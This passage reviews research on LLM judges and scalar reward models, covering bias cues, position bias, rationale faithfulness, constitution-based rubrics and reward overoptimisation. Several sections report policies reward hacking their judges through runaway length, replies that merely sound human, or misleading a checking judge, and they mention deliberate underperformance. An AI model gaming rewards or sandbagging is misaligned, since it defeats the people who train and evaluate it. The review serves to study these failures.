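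| Reward head, Llama-3.1-8B | with bias examples | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

On ordinary data, the judge was much less biased than the scalar model with the same base, by 12.6 points. The bias examples reduced that gap to 1.4 points, and a scalar model with a different base had the lowest rate of all.

These rates again average twelve biases for the judge but nine for the scalar models, and they can't be corrected without separate figures for each bias. For the untrained Qwen2.5-7B judge, dropping the three extra biases lowers the average from 26.9% to 24.6%. A shift of that size in either direction could outweigh the 1.4-point difference, but it could not account for the 12.6-point difference.

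That larger gap has other possible causes. The judge's training data included GPT-4o's rationales, while the scalar model's contained only preferences. The scalar model was also trained at five times the learning rate and for two epochs instead of one, so it may have moved further from the base model. Con-J's comparison with a scalar model had the same weakness.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effects of data and loss on the scalar model separately. Adding the bias examples lowered the rate from 33.3% to 14.4% with the hinge loss and from 30.4% to 12.2% with InfoNCE, a drop of 18 to 19 points. Switching from the hinge loss to InfoNCE lowered it by only two or three points.

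The rates for judges also vary irregularly. With bias examples and ordinary pairs in ratios of 1:4, 2:4, 3:4 and 4:4, the rates were 10.8%, 15.1%, 11.1% and 11.9%, respectively. Nothing about the data explains the jump at 2:4. If the jump reflects ordinary variation between training runs, a difference of one or two points between a judge and a scalar model is too small to interpret.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger generative judges were less sensitive to bias than smaller ones, whereas the scalar models had low sensitivity at every size. This is an argument for using a reward head when a developer needs a small, inexpensive reward model.

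#### How much the rationale adds

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of the judge without rationales in the first stage, so it learned to state only a verdict before going through the same reinforcement learning with bias examples. Its bias sensitivity rate was 14.3%. With rationales from a teacher model, the rate was 14.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 12.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 10.8% for GPT-4o.

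Rationales from all three teachers lowered the rate, but the reduction ranged from 0.2 to 3.5 points depending on the teacher, so the choice of teacher mattered almost as much as having rationales at all. Skipping the first stage gave 12.7%, which is lower than the rate with one of the three teachers. Removing the bias examples from the full method had a larger effect, raising the rate from 10.8% to 20.7%.

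The version without rationales also did no better than the scalar model, at 14.3% against 12.2%. Removing the reward head gave no visible protection by itself, which agrees with the earlier evidence on verdict-token rewards, though the same caveat about averages applies.

### Resistance to the cue, or dislike of it?

All three models trained on bias examples were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate with the cue than without it. Adding the cue should make little difference to a judge that ignores it, so these models may have learned to penalise it, marking down any answer that sounds confident or cites a source.

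The training data would allow a judge to learn to penalize the cues instead of ignoring them. Zhou and colleagues added the stylistic and identity cues only to bad answers. For bandwagon bias, the prompt always claims that the majority prefers the worse answer, so a judge that contradicted the majority would get every such pair right. The tests for stylistic cues and the majority claim follow the same pattern, so a judge that penalizes the cue would score at least as well as one that ignores it. Li and colleagues' sycophancy test, described earlier, had this flaw too. The gender and race tests reverse the training pattern by putting the cue on the better answer, so a learned penalty would lower accuracy there. But Zhou and colleagues report only overall averages for the trained models, which could hide such a drop.

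Park and colleagues had warned about the problem in 2024. Their OffsetBias data consist of about 8,500 bad answers with attractive features, most written by GPT-4, and they acknowledged that such data "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction". When they added the data to FsfairX, its accuracy on the length cases of EvalBiasBench doubled to 82.4%. Its accuracy on cases where the worse answer repeats familiar knowledge fell from 91.7% to 58.3%, though that category has only 24 verdicts.

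In Zhou and colleagues' results, the side effects of adding more bias examples suggest overcorrection. The scalar model's agreement with JudgeBench, a test of difficult factual and reasoning questions, was 57.1% with four times as many bias examples as ordinary rejected answers, compared with 62.3% with none. The judge's agreement with RMB, a broad preference benchmark, fell from 61.6% to 53.2% at the highest ratio. The researchers suspect overfitting to the bias-related features. But if the judge's penalty on the cue grew with the number of examples, its extra accuracy on pairs with the cue should have grown too. That extra accuracy showed no clear trend, at 5.3, 0.2, 8.9 and 6.9 points across the four ratios.

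Even an unbiased judge could be more accurate on the altered pairs, because the filter selected clearer ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved these pairs in their altered form, so a strong judge could see that the preferred answer was better. The original pairs did not go through this filter, and some have doubtful labels.

Skywork-V2 on Llama did not go through this training, so it gives a rough idea of how large that effect might be. It judged 510 of the original pairs wrongly, and got 243 of those (48%) right after the cue was added. The published accuracies imply a share of about 60% for the Llama scalar model trained on bias examples and about 25% for the one trained on ordinary data. Much of the gain may therefore come from clearer pairs. The comparison is imperfect because Fein and colleagues found that recent Skywork models give padded answers lower scores, so Skywork-V2 may also penalize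 some of the cues.

A simple experiment would settle this by adding the same stylistic cues to the better answers and checking whether accuracy falls. Zhou and colleagues do not report such a test, and one-sided tests remain common. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), for example, adds fabricated citations and professional formatting only to incorrect answers.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid the flaw in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*. They trained Qwen3-4B to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions, with a claim such as "90% of people choose X" in the prompt. The claim supported the correct answer half the time, so always following it or always opposing it wouldn't help the model. A penalty for following the claim to a wrong answer further discouraged the model from relying on the claim.

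On validation questions, the model's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 78.3% when the majority was right and from 63.3% to 68.7% when the majority was wrong. There is no sign of overcorrection, since a model that had learned to oppose the majority would have done better when the majority was wrong. There is also no sign that the model became independent of the majority, because the gap between the two cases grew slightly, from 8.0 to 9.6 points. The model had mainly become better at answering the questions. For a different cue, irrelevant distracting information, the gap did shrink, from 32.9 to 7.8 points.

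### Position bias

Position bias can arise only when a judge sees the answers together. It is among the largest biases for weaker generative judges. In JudgeBiasBench, moving the better answer from first to second place reversed 52.8% of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts and 45.8% of Qwen3-8B's. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, the figure was 8 to 10%.

A strict test that controls for position bias presents each pair in both orders and counts a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the better answer both times. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 50% on an ordinary test but 0% on this one.

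Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the strict test on Qwen3-4B in *ConsistRM*. The model's accuracy averaged 59.9% across RewardBench and JudgeBench. Reinforcement learning with human labels raised it to only 61.3%, while their own method, which uses no human labels, raised it to 65.2%.

In ConsistRM, the judge compares each pair of answers eight times. The method averages the eight verdicts, counting +1 for the second answer and −1 for the first, and adds the average of the labels it gave that pair in earlier rounds. The sign of the sum becomes the new training label. For example, if five of the eight verdicts favor the second answer, their average is +0.25. If the earlier labels average −0.5, the sum is −0.25 and the new label favors the first answer. Correct judgments also earn a small bonus if their critiques resemble the other critiques of the same pair.

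Some of the improvement on the strict test comes from better judgment in general. The results on RewardBench allow a rough separation. Let s be the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders and d the share on which its verdict depends on the order. If the better answer comes first half the time, accuracy in a single-order test is

$$a = s + \frac{d}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = 2(a - s)$$

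The untrained model scored 78.6% in the ordinary test and 69.7% in the strict one, so its verdict depended on the order of the answers in about 18% of pairs. After training with ConsistRM, the scores were 80.3% and 74.2%, and the share of pairs where order mattered fell to about 12%. After training with human labels, that share was about 17%.

It isn't obvious why the method should reduce position bias. It doesn't compare verdicts across the two orders, so a judge that always prefers the first answer would look consistent over eight runs. Liang and colleagues attribute the reduction to more reliable training labels, but they don't test that explanation separately.

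Training against one cue may also reduce position bias. In the experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B chose the correct answer 92.3% of the time when it came first and 41.0% when it came second. After training with majority claims alone, the figures were 87.8% and 63.0%, which narrowed the gap from about 51 points to about 25.

### Separate grades and longer answers

A generative judge can also avoid position bias by grading each answer separately, as a scalar model does, but written grades are coarse. *Long-form RewardBench*, by Huang, He and colleagues (2026), tests judges on answers that average about 3,000 tokens. For most tasks the judge must identify the best of four answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in 73.6% of cases when it saw the answers together and in 40.8% when it graded them separately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 41.1%. Both often gave several answers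 the same grade, which a reward head almost never does, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error.

When the judges could compare answers directly, the best reward-head models and the best generative judges scored about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model scored 74.9%, GPT-4.1 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 74.4%. Huang and colleagues found generative judges stronger in mathematics, largely because Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in 90.2% of the mathematics pairs. Claude Opus 4 (80.1%) and GPT-4.1 (78.4%) were close to the small Skywork model (78.7%).

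The designs differed more in how they handled length. Huang and colleagues inserted false or harmful statements into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and inserted similar but correct or harmless statements at the same positions in the better answers. GPT-4o found the errors less reliably as the answers grew longer, and missed them most often when they were in the middle. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model was less affected by length, but did better when the error was near the end. This comparison includes only one model of each design, so the differences could come from the particular models rather than the designs.

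In a further experiment, the researchers divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length, trained scalar models and generative judges on each group, and tested all of them on long answers. The scalar models did about equally well whichever group they were trained on. The generative judges did better after training on longer pairs, and their results also depended more on the base model.

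This is evidence that a reward head generalizes to longer answers more easily than a generative judge does. But the evidence is about accuracy, and a reward head could transfer a learned bias just as easily. Huang and colleagues did not test this, which would require training both designs on short answers with a known bias and then measuring that bias on long ones.

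## Do the stated reasons produce the verdict?

A rationale can protect a judge against bias only if the verdict depends on it. The judge may instead pick the better answer but give reasons that don't explain why it is better, or choose an answer for a surface feature such as length and then write reasons to fit. Putting the rationale before the verdict doesn't prevent this, because the model has processed both answers before it starts writing, and its hidden state may already favour one.

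Reading a rationale may not reveal that it was written to fit the verdict, as with Con-J's judgment on the two dates. A more direct test would be to replace the rationale with one that argues for the other answer and see whether the verdict changes. The studies described here did not include this test of their trained judges.

### Con-J's reasons and verdicts

Ye and colleagues saved five copies of the judge Con-J after training on between 2,000 and 50,000 pairs of judgments. They had GPT-4o rate each rationale's correctness from 1 to 5 and its consistency with the verdict from 1 to 3. With more training, the verdicts and rationales became more correct but less consistent with each other. They left out questions on which GPT-4o disagreed with the human label, so the ratings probably cover the clearer cases.

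One of their examples concerns soldiers who have to build a 2,000-metre line. They average 350 metres a day for three days, and the question is how many metres a day they need over the remaining two. The correct calculation is

$$(2000 - 350 \times 3) \div 2 = 950 \div 2 = 475$$

Answer 1 sets up the calculation correctly but gets 1,400 instead of 950 for the part in brackets, and arrives at 700. Answer 2 arrives at 475. Con-J chose answer 2, but its rationale described answer 1 as "straightforward and accurate" and credited answer 2 only with a slightly simplified expression and a correct result. The results differ, so the answers can't both be accurate, and the rationale never mentions the arithmetic error that explains the difference.

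GPT-4o gave this rationale 2 out of 5 for correctness and 1 out of 3 for consistency. A revised version of the paper lists a consistency of 2 for the same text, which suggests that the ratings are rough. We can't tell from the rationale whether Con-J detected the error without mentioning it or preferred answer 2 because that answer shows one more line of working.

Ye and colleagues suspect that verdicts improved faster than reasoning because the preference data supervise only the verdict. Con-J's filter checks only the verdict, so the judgment about the soldiers would pass, and training would make its faulty reasoning more likely along with its correct verdict. Even a rationale that argued for answer 1 would pass if the judge then named answer 2.

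The rationales contained useful information, since the untrained model chose the preferred answer more often when the researchers gave it the rationales, and those from better-trained copies helped more. But a rationale usually reveals which answer its writer favours, so the untrained model could have followed that hint even if the rationale gave no sound reason.

### How often right verdicts have wrong reasons

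*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) measures how often a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In its example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and a short list of advice, and the other explains the physiology of stage fright. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points.

To check reasons at scale, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference rationale for every pair in three benchmarks. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of several human annotators. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference (human choices between answers to ordinary user requests) supply only labels, so Gemini was given the winning answer and wrote a rationale for it. Gemini then extracted the decisive points from each reference, looked for them in the judge's rationale, and passed or failed that rationale. Vague remarks,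 such as that one answer is more detailed, fail.

The last three columns show the share of right verdicts whose reasons failed:

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Failed reasons, HelpSteer3 | Failed reasons, RewardBench 2 | Failed reasons, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning mode | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5, chat mode | 77.5% | 20.5% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning mode | 79.9% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
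| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 77.5% | 29.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat mode | 75.9% | 24.9% | 13.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RRM-32B (trained as a judge) | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

Accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by less than 6 points among these judges, while the share of failed reasons varies fivefold. Lai and colleagues conclude that reasoning before judging improves the reasons. That holds for GPT-5 and Claude, but DeepSeek's reasons failed more often in its reasoning mode on all three benchmarks.

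A rationale can fail without being biased. It may be vague, or it may give a valid reason that the reference doesn't mention. The researchers accept this in principle but argue that the low failure rates of strong models show that the references are fairly objective. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates, at 1.6 to 5.6%, but these are poor evidence of objectivity because it also wrote the references and marked the rationales. GPT-5's and Claude's rates are better evidence.

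Human annotators also checked Gemini's marking of the rationales for 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts. Measured against their decisions, Gemini's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.90. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a checker that passed every rationale would score 0.75 if F1 measures how well Gemini identifies acceptable rationales and 60% of them are acceptable. The annotators compared the rationales with Gemini's references, so their check doesn't establish that the references were right.

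The references have a more serious weakness when only a label is available, because Gemini was told which answer won and asked to explain why. If the answers did not differ materially, it was told to justify the label by minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting. So if annotators chose an answer for its layout, the reference will praise the layout, and a judge that does the same will pass. Con-J's hints carry the same risk.

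### Rewarding the reasons

Lai and colleagues also used the check for training. Their judges, built on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, received a reward of 1 only if the verdict was correct and the rationale passed. A comparison group received the reward for any correct verdict. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, checked the rationales during training because Gemini would have cost too much.

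They then trained a Qwen3-8B policy on each judge's verdicts. The last column gives the policy's average score on eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before this training.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Failed reasons, HelpSteer3 | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Failed reasons, RewardBench 2 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 82.7% | 24.6% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict rewarded | 72.9% | 44.6% | 89.2% | 25.9% | 57.6 |
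| 8B, verdict and reasons rewarded | 73.1% | 34.6% | 89.8% | 21.7% | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 20.1% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict rewarded | 75.5% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 29.0% | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdict and reasons rewarded | 76.3% | 29.2% | 92.0% | 14.6% | 61.7 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the larger judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons clearly worse, much as Con-J's consistency fell while its verdicts improved. The same training hardly changed the smaller judge's reasons. Rewarding both the verdict and the reasons lowered the failure rate at both sizes, though accuracy rose by less than a point in three of the four comparisons with verdict-only training.

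Some of the drop in failed reasons was to be expected, because the judges were trained on references written by Gemini and tested against more Gemini references. A judge could learn which points Gemini tends to mention without basing its verdict on them. The researchers also did not test the judges with padding, flattery or other cues, so it is unknown whether better reasons made them less biased.

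The policies gained about two points over those trained with verdict-only judges, but the gain was uneven. With the 8-billion-parameter judges, rewarding reasons raised the policy's score on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 from 58.3 to 64.2, still below the 67.6 it had before any of this training. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the score fell from 30.3 to 26.9. Two of the more consistent gains came on WildBench and Arena-Hard, where language models judge the answers.

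Lai and colleagues claim that sound reasons predict a judge's usefulness in training far better than accuracy does. Across seven judges, the share of pairs on which a judge gave both the right verdict and reasons rated sound correlated with the average score of the policy trained with that judge at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy alone correlated at 0.22 to 0.38.

Much of that contrast depends on one judge. RRM-32B had ordinary accuracy but gave the worst reasons, and the policy trained on it got worse. Without RRM-32B, the published figures give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for verdicts with sound reasons and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Sound reasons still predict better, but with only six judges from one model family, we can't tell by how much. The policy might also have got worse because of some other flaw in RRM-32B.

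*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses a finer measure of the reasons. The judge lists its reasons in order. Its reward is zero if the verdict is wrong and otherwise depends on the list's average precision, which measures how well the list matches human reasons and gives more credit for matches near the top. Suppose annotators gave two reasons and the judge lists three. The score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83, if the judge's first and third reasons match, but (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58, if its second and third do. So if annotators cited a factual error but not formatting, a judge that lists formatting first and the error second gets a lower reward than one that lists the error first.

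### Letting the judge compare its own reasons

Reference rationales are expensive, and Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRM*, do without them. They sample several analyses of the same two answers, pair one that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong verdict, and train the judge to prefer the former. The judge also receives its ordinary training on answers.

In use, the judge writes eight analyses. It uses the one it generated with the most confidence as a reference and compares the other seven with it. The judge then decides the verdict by a vote among the analyses that win these comparisons. If none wins, or the vote is tied, it adds the reference analysis to the vote.

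The results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model show the effect of each step. The last column uses the strict test of position bias.

| Version | Accuracy, four benchmarks | Right in both orders, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.7% | 54.3% |
| Trained on answers only | 73.5% | 59.7% |
| Trained on answers and analyses | 75.2% | 61.7% |
| Same, also comparing analyses in use | 76.4% | 64.5% |

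Part of the gain in training came from having more data. When Qin and colleagues replaced the pairs of analyses with the same number of ordinary answer pairs, accuracy on two of the benchmarks averaged 79.1%, against 80.3% with the analyses.

They also report a lead of 2.8 points over a judge that used the same amount of computation to vote over 15 analyses. But that judge's scores are almost identical to those of the version trained on answers only, so the lead seems to reflect a difference in training as well as in use. Keeping the trained model but choosing the voting analyses at random lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, which is a better estimate of what comparing the analyses adds.

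ReflectRM doesn't independently check whether a reason is sound. It treats an analysis as better when its verdict matches the label. Training never compares two analyses with the same verdict, so it doesn't directly teach the judge to prefer an analysis that finds the soldiers' arithmetic error to one that misses it. Qin and colleagues don't report how often correct verdicts had bad reasons, and they didn't train a policy with the judge.

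The paper's case study shows the difficulty. A user asks for succinct replies. Both answers promise to be brief, but the second adds "How can I assist you today?" In its most confident analysis, the judge prefers the first answer because the extra question may be unnecessary. In another analysis, it praises the question as proactive engagement. The judge decides that this other analysis is more comprehensive and changes its verdict, which then matches the human label. But the reason it rejected fits the user's request at least as well. If the annotator just liked the friendlier ending, the method has selected a better-sounding justification for that preference.

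*Judging the Justification* (2026) introduces DECERT, a method that ranks judgments with the same correct verdict by whether their arguments are valid and well supported. A valid reason can count even if it doesn't match a reference. DECERT still ranks a correct verdict above a well-argued wrong one, so mistaken labels remain a problem.

### Rubrics with visible weights

A rubric restricts the judge further. It lists criteria in advance, a language model scores the answer on each one, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a reward:

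$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is its weight. A generative judge can praise accuracy and then choose the longer answer. A rubric's total is determined by its scores and weights, so if an answer gains reward for flattery, at least one of them must be responsible.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a reward from Anthropic's published constitution, a long document on how its Claude models should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the constitution into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scale and the passage it came from. The researchers used 89 of these in their experiments, choosing those that varied enough between answers or that they wanted to adjust.

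Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored a set of answers on the criteria and also ranked them with the constitution as a guide. A linear regression, fitted separately for each model, found the weights on the criteria that best predicted its rankings. Although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

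Gemma's positive weight doesn't prove that its rankings rewarded flattery itself, because when a fit includes many related criteria, a weight can absorb the effect of something else. But that weight would still have rewarded sycophantic answers in training, and it is visible to anyone who reads the list. In a scalar reward model, the same incentive would be spread over billions of weights.

The researchers then set a penalty by hand. They used each modified reward to choose the best of several existing answers to every prompt, and trained the model to imitate the chosen answers. To measure the effect, they asked the model to rate the same text from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings for all three models, including on written arguments, which had not appeared in training. Some of the gap remained, partly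 because of errors in the sycophancy scores.

An early criterion for those scores was the presence of praise, which would have penalized deserved compliments too. In the revised version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer and checks whether the assessment changes. Changing one input and observing the result comes closer to testing a cause than reading a rationale does.

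A rubric can also keep out a bias that the labels contain. Gaebler and colleagues asked models to recommend either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men to people whose names and pronouns suggested a gender. They then altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour stereotypical recommendations. Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models increasingly followed the stereotype, in film recommendations as well, while policies trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric had a criterion for whether a response treated people differently by gender, but none for which gender a job was supposed to suit, so it could learn little of the stereotype from the altered labels.

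### What a rubric can miss

The formula guarantees only that the total follows from the scores, which a language model still assigns. If the model overlooks the soldiers' arithmetic error, it will give both answers full marks for accuracy, and no choice of weights can then separate them on that point.

Small biases in the grader can also add up. If padding raises an answer's score by 0.05 on each of 20 criteria, all with a weight of 1, the padded answer gains a full point even though no criterion mentions length. In a second version, Gaebler and colleagues required positive weights for desirable behaviour and negative weights for undesirable behaviour. That wouldn't prevent this problem, because all 20 weights could have the right sign.

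Behaviour that the rubric omits has no weight to inspect or change. Some behaviour is hard to include. The researchers left out deliberate underperformance, for example, because a single answer can't show it unless the grader knows what the model can do. They also set aside most of the 329 criteria because the behaviour those criteria describe rarely varied in their sample of answers, but a policy could start to produce that behaviour during training. Their own policies had little chance to do so because they only imitated answers chosen from a fixed set. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether a policy that writes new answers throughout training would learn to exploit the rubric.

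## Does the advantage last when a policy is trained on the judge's reward?

Few experiments have trained policies on both kinds of reward, and their results are mixed. In one, a policy trained on a scalar reward came to write extremely long answers and a policy trained on a generative judge did not, but the two runs differed in several other ways. In another, the generative judge ranked answers much better than the scalar model, but the policy trained on it was hardly better. A third experiment compared generative judges with and without reasoning. The policy trained on the judges that reasoned learned to mislead even the stronger judge that checked the results, so those judges seemed to resist reward hacking until the researchers read the answers.

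### Why a small bias can grow

Suppose one answer in a hundred is worthless but has a feature that makes a judge rate it above every ordinary answer. About 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the fault lowers the judge's accuracy on a fixed test set by at most two points. In best-of-n sampling with 100 answers, at least one has the feature 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and the judge then picks a worthless answer. Reinforcement learning also makes these answers more common, because each time the policy writes one, training raises the probability that it will write another.

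Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about rubrics in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. They argue that scoring errors only add noise when the answers are fixed, but a policy trained on the scores has an incentive to exploit systematic errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the harm develops. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of human annotators and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller scalar reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against each of them, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model. The small model's scores kept rising. The gold scores rose at first and then fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation. Two formulas fit the gold scores:

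$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point. The constant α describes the initial gain and β the losses that build up later, and both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the distance follows directly from the number of answers:

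$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward is 0.90 at n = 16. It peaks at 1.00 when n is about 148, then falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more preference data gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty helped no more than stopping early would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

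Simple random error can't explain the fall. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the quality, each extra point of reward brings two-thirds of a point of quality. The policy's quality rises less than its reward, but it never falls. A fall in quality must therefore come from a different kind of error, possibly a bias that grows stronger in unusual answers.

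More preference data raises the limit only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer scalar reward models. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, letting the policy move further brings no additional gain and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, which would take a developer from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Their theory also assumes that the labels follow true quality apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover biases that annotators share.

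Overoptimisation doesn't require a reward head. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods. The formula that describes overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

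### Runaway length in Echo-N1

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report the sharpest contrast between the two kinds of reward. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model for emotionally supportive conversation. As the scalar reward model, they fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM on their own preference data. On the same data, they trained generative judges with 8 and 32 billion parameters that infer what the user needs before choosing between two replies.

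The scalar model did better on fixed tests. It was right on 98.0% of pairs from the same source as the training data, compared with 93.3% for the larger generative judge. On pairs with replies from a different language model, the figures were 78.3% and 69.0%. The true gap may be smaller, because the generative judge had to be right in both orders, which is a stricter test.

The ranking reversed in reinforcement learning. With WorldPM as the reward, replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps, whatever their content. This happened with both GRPO and DAPO, a related algorithm. With the generative judge, the reward rose steadily and the policy did not become extremely verbose.

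Zhang and colleagues blame the training data, in which the preferred replies were typically longer. They checked by hand and found that longer replies were often better, so WorldPM had apparently learned to use length, a useful sign of quality, as its main criterion. A length penalty might have stopped the drift, though in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment such a penalty came with fewer correct answers.

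The two rewards also differed in form. The generative judge compared each reply with a fixed reference reply and gave 1 if the new reply was better and 0 if it wasn't, while WorldPM gave each reply a score with no such ceiling. If that score rises by 0.01 per word, 500 extra words add 5 points and 1,000 add 10, but under the generative judge, lengthening a reply that already beats the reference can't raise its reward.

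To test this, the researchers gave WorldPM a reference reply too. Reward hacking then began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. Making WorldPM's reward binary also delayed the hacking. The form of the reward therefore explains part of the contrast, but WorldPM still failed even with a reference reply.

The remaining difference could come from the reward head, the missing rationale, the base model or its size. The run with the generative judge also used a separate reward for sounding human, which may itself have discouraged rambling replies. It is unclear whether the scalar run used this reward too.

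That second reward came from another generative judge, and its development shows that writing reasons doesn't prevent reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues trained one version that saw only the reply and another that also saw the conversation. They tested both on ordinary examples and on replies that had fooled earlier judges:

| Judge of human-like style | Ordinary test | Replies that fooled earlier judges | As a reward |
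|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% | severe reward hacking |
| Also sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% | usable |

A developer who relied on these tests would have chosen the wrong judge. The policy trained on the first version wrote natural-sounding replies that lacked logical consistency. A judge that isn't given the conversation can't assess whether a reply fits it, and the tests did not measure that ability.

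### Good rankings, poor rewards

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *RRC*, training a scalar reward model and a generative judge from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 40,500 human comparisons. They repeated this with an 8-billion-parameter model. Only the generative judges were also trained on the annotators' written reasons.

The 3-billion-parameter generative judge ranked answers significantly better than its scalar counterpart on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The researchers then used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO. These are the scores of policies that reason before answering:

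| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, scalar | 30.5 | 48.7 | 42.6 |
| 3B, generative, probability as reward | 31.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| 3B, generative, ranking within the group | 36.4 | 55.6 | 45.6 |
| 3B, generative, comparison with anchors | 35.8 | 56.8 | 46.4 |
| 8B, scalar | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| 8B, generative, probability as reward | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| 8B, generative, ranking within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
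| 8B, generative, comparison with anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |

When the reward was the probability of the verdict, as is usual, the policy trained with the smaller generative judge led by only 0.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. The policy trained with the larger one led by 2.6 points there but was behind on WildBench and in mathematics, so most of that judge's advantage in ranking had disappeared.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between comparing answers and scoring them. To score each new answer, they had the judge compare it with a reference answer from the policy, and used the probability that the judge would prefer the new one. But once a judge has written its reasons, its verdict is nearly settled, so this probability tends to be close to 0 or 1. In a related judge that rated single answers, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

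GRPO makes this worse. Within each group of answers to a prompt, it subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers in a group clearly beat the reference, and the judge gives four of them a probability of 0.990 and the other four 0.995. After normalisation, the first four have a reward of −1 and the others +1. The policy then learns from a difference of 0.005, which may reflect only how firmly the judge worded its reasons.

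#### Counting wins

Wang and colleagues' repair uses only the judge's choices. In the first version, the judge compares the answers in a group with each other, and each answer gets 0.1 for every answer it beats. With eight answers and consistent verdicts, the rewards run from 0 to 0.7 in equal steps. If the verdicts are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method gives priority to the verdicts with the most support over repeated runs and drops any that would complete a circle.

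In the second version, the judge compares each answer with eight "anchor" answers, which a fixed reference model wrote before training. Each answer gets a reward of 0.1 for every anchor it beats. The anchors stay the same throughout training, so the standard doesn't shift as the policy improves.

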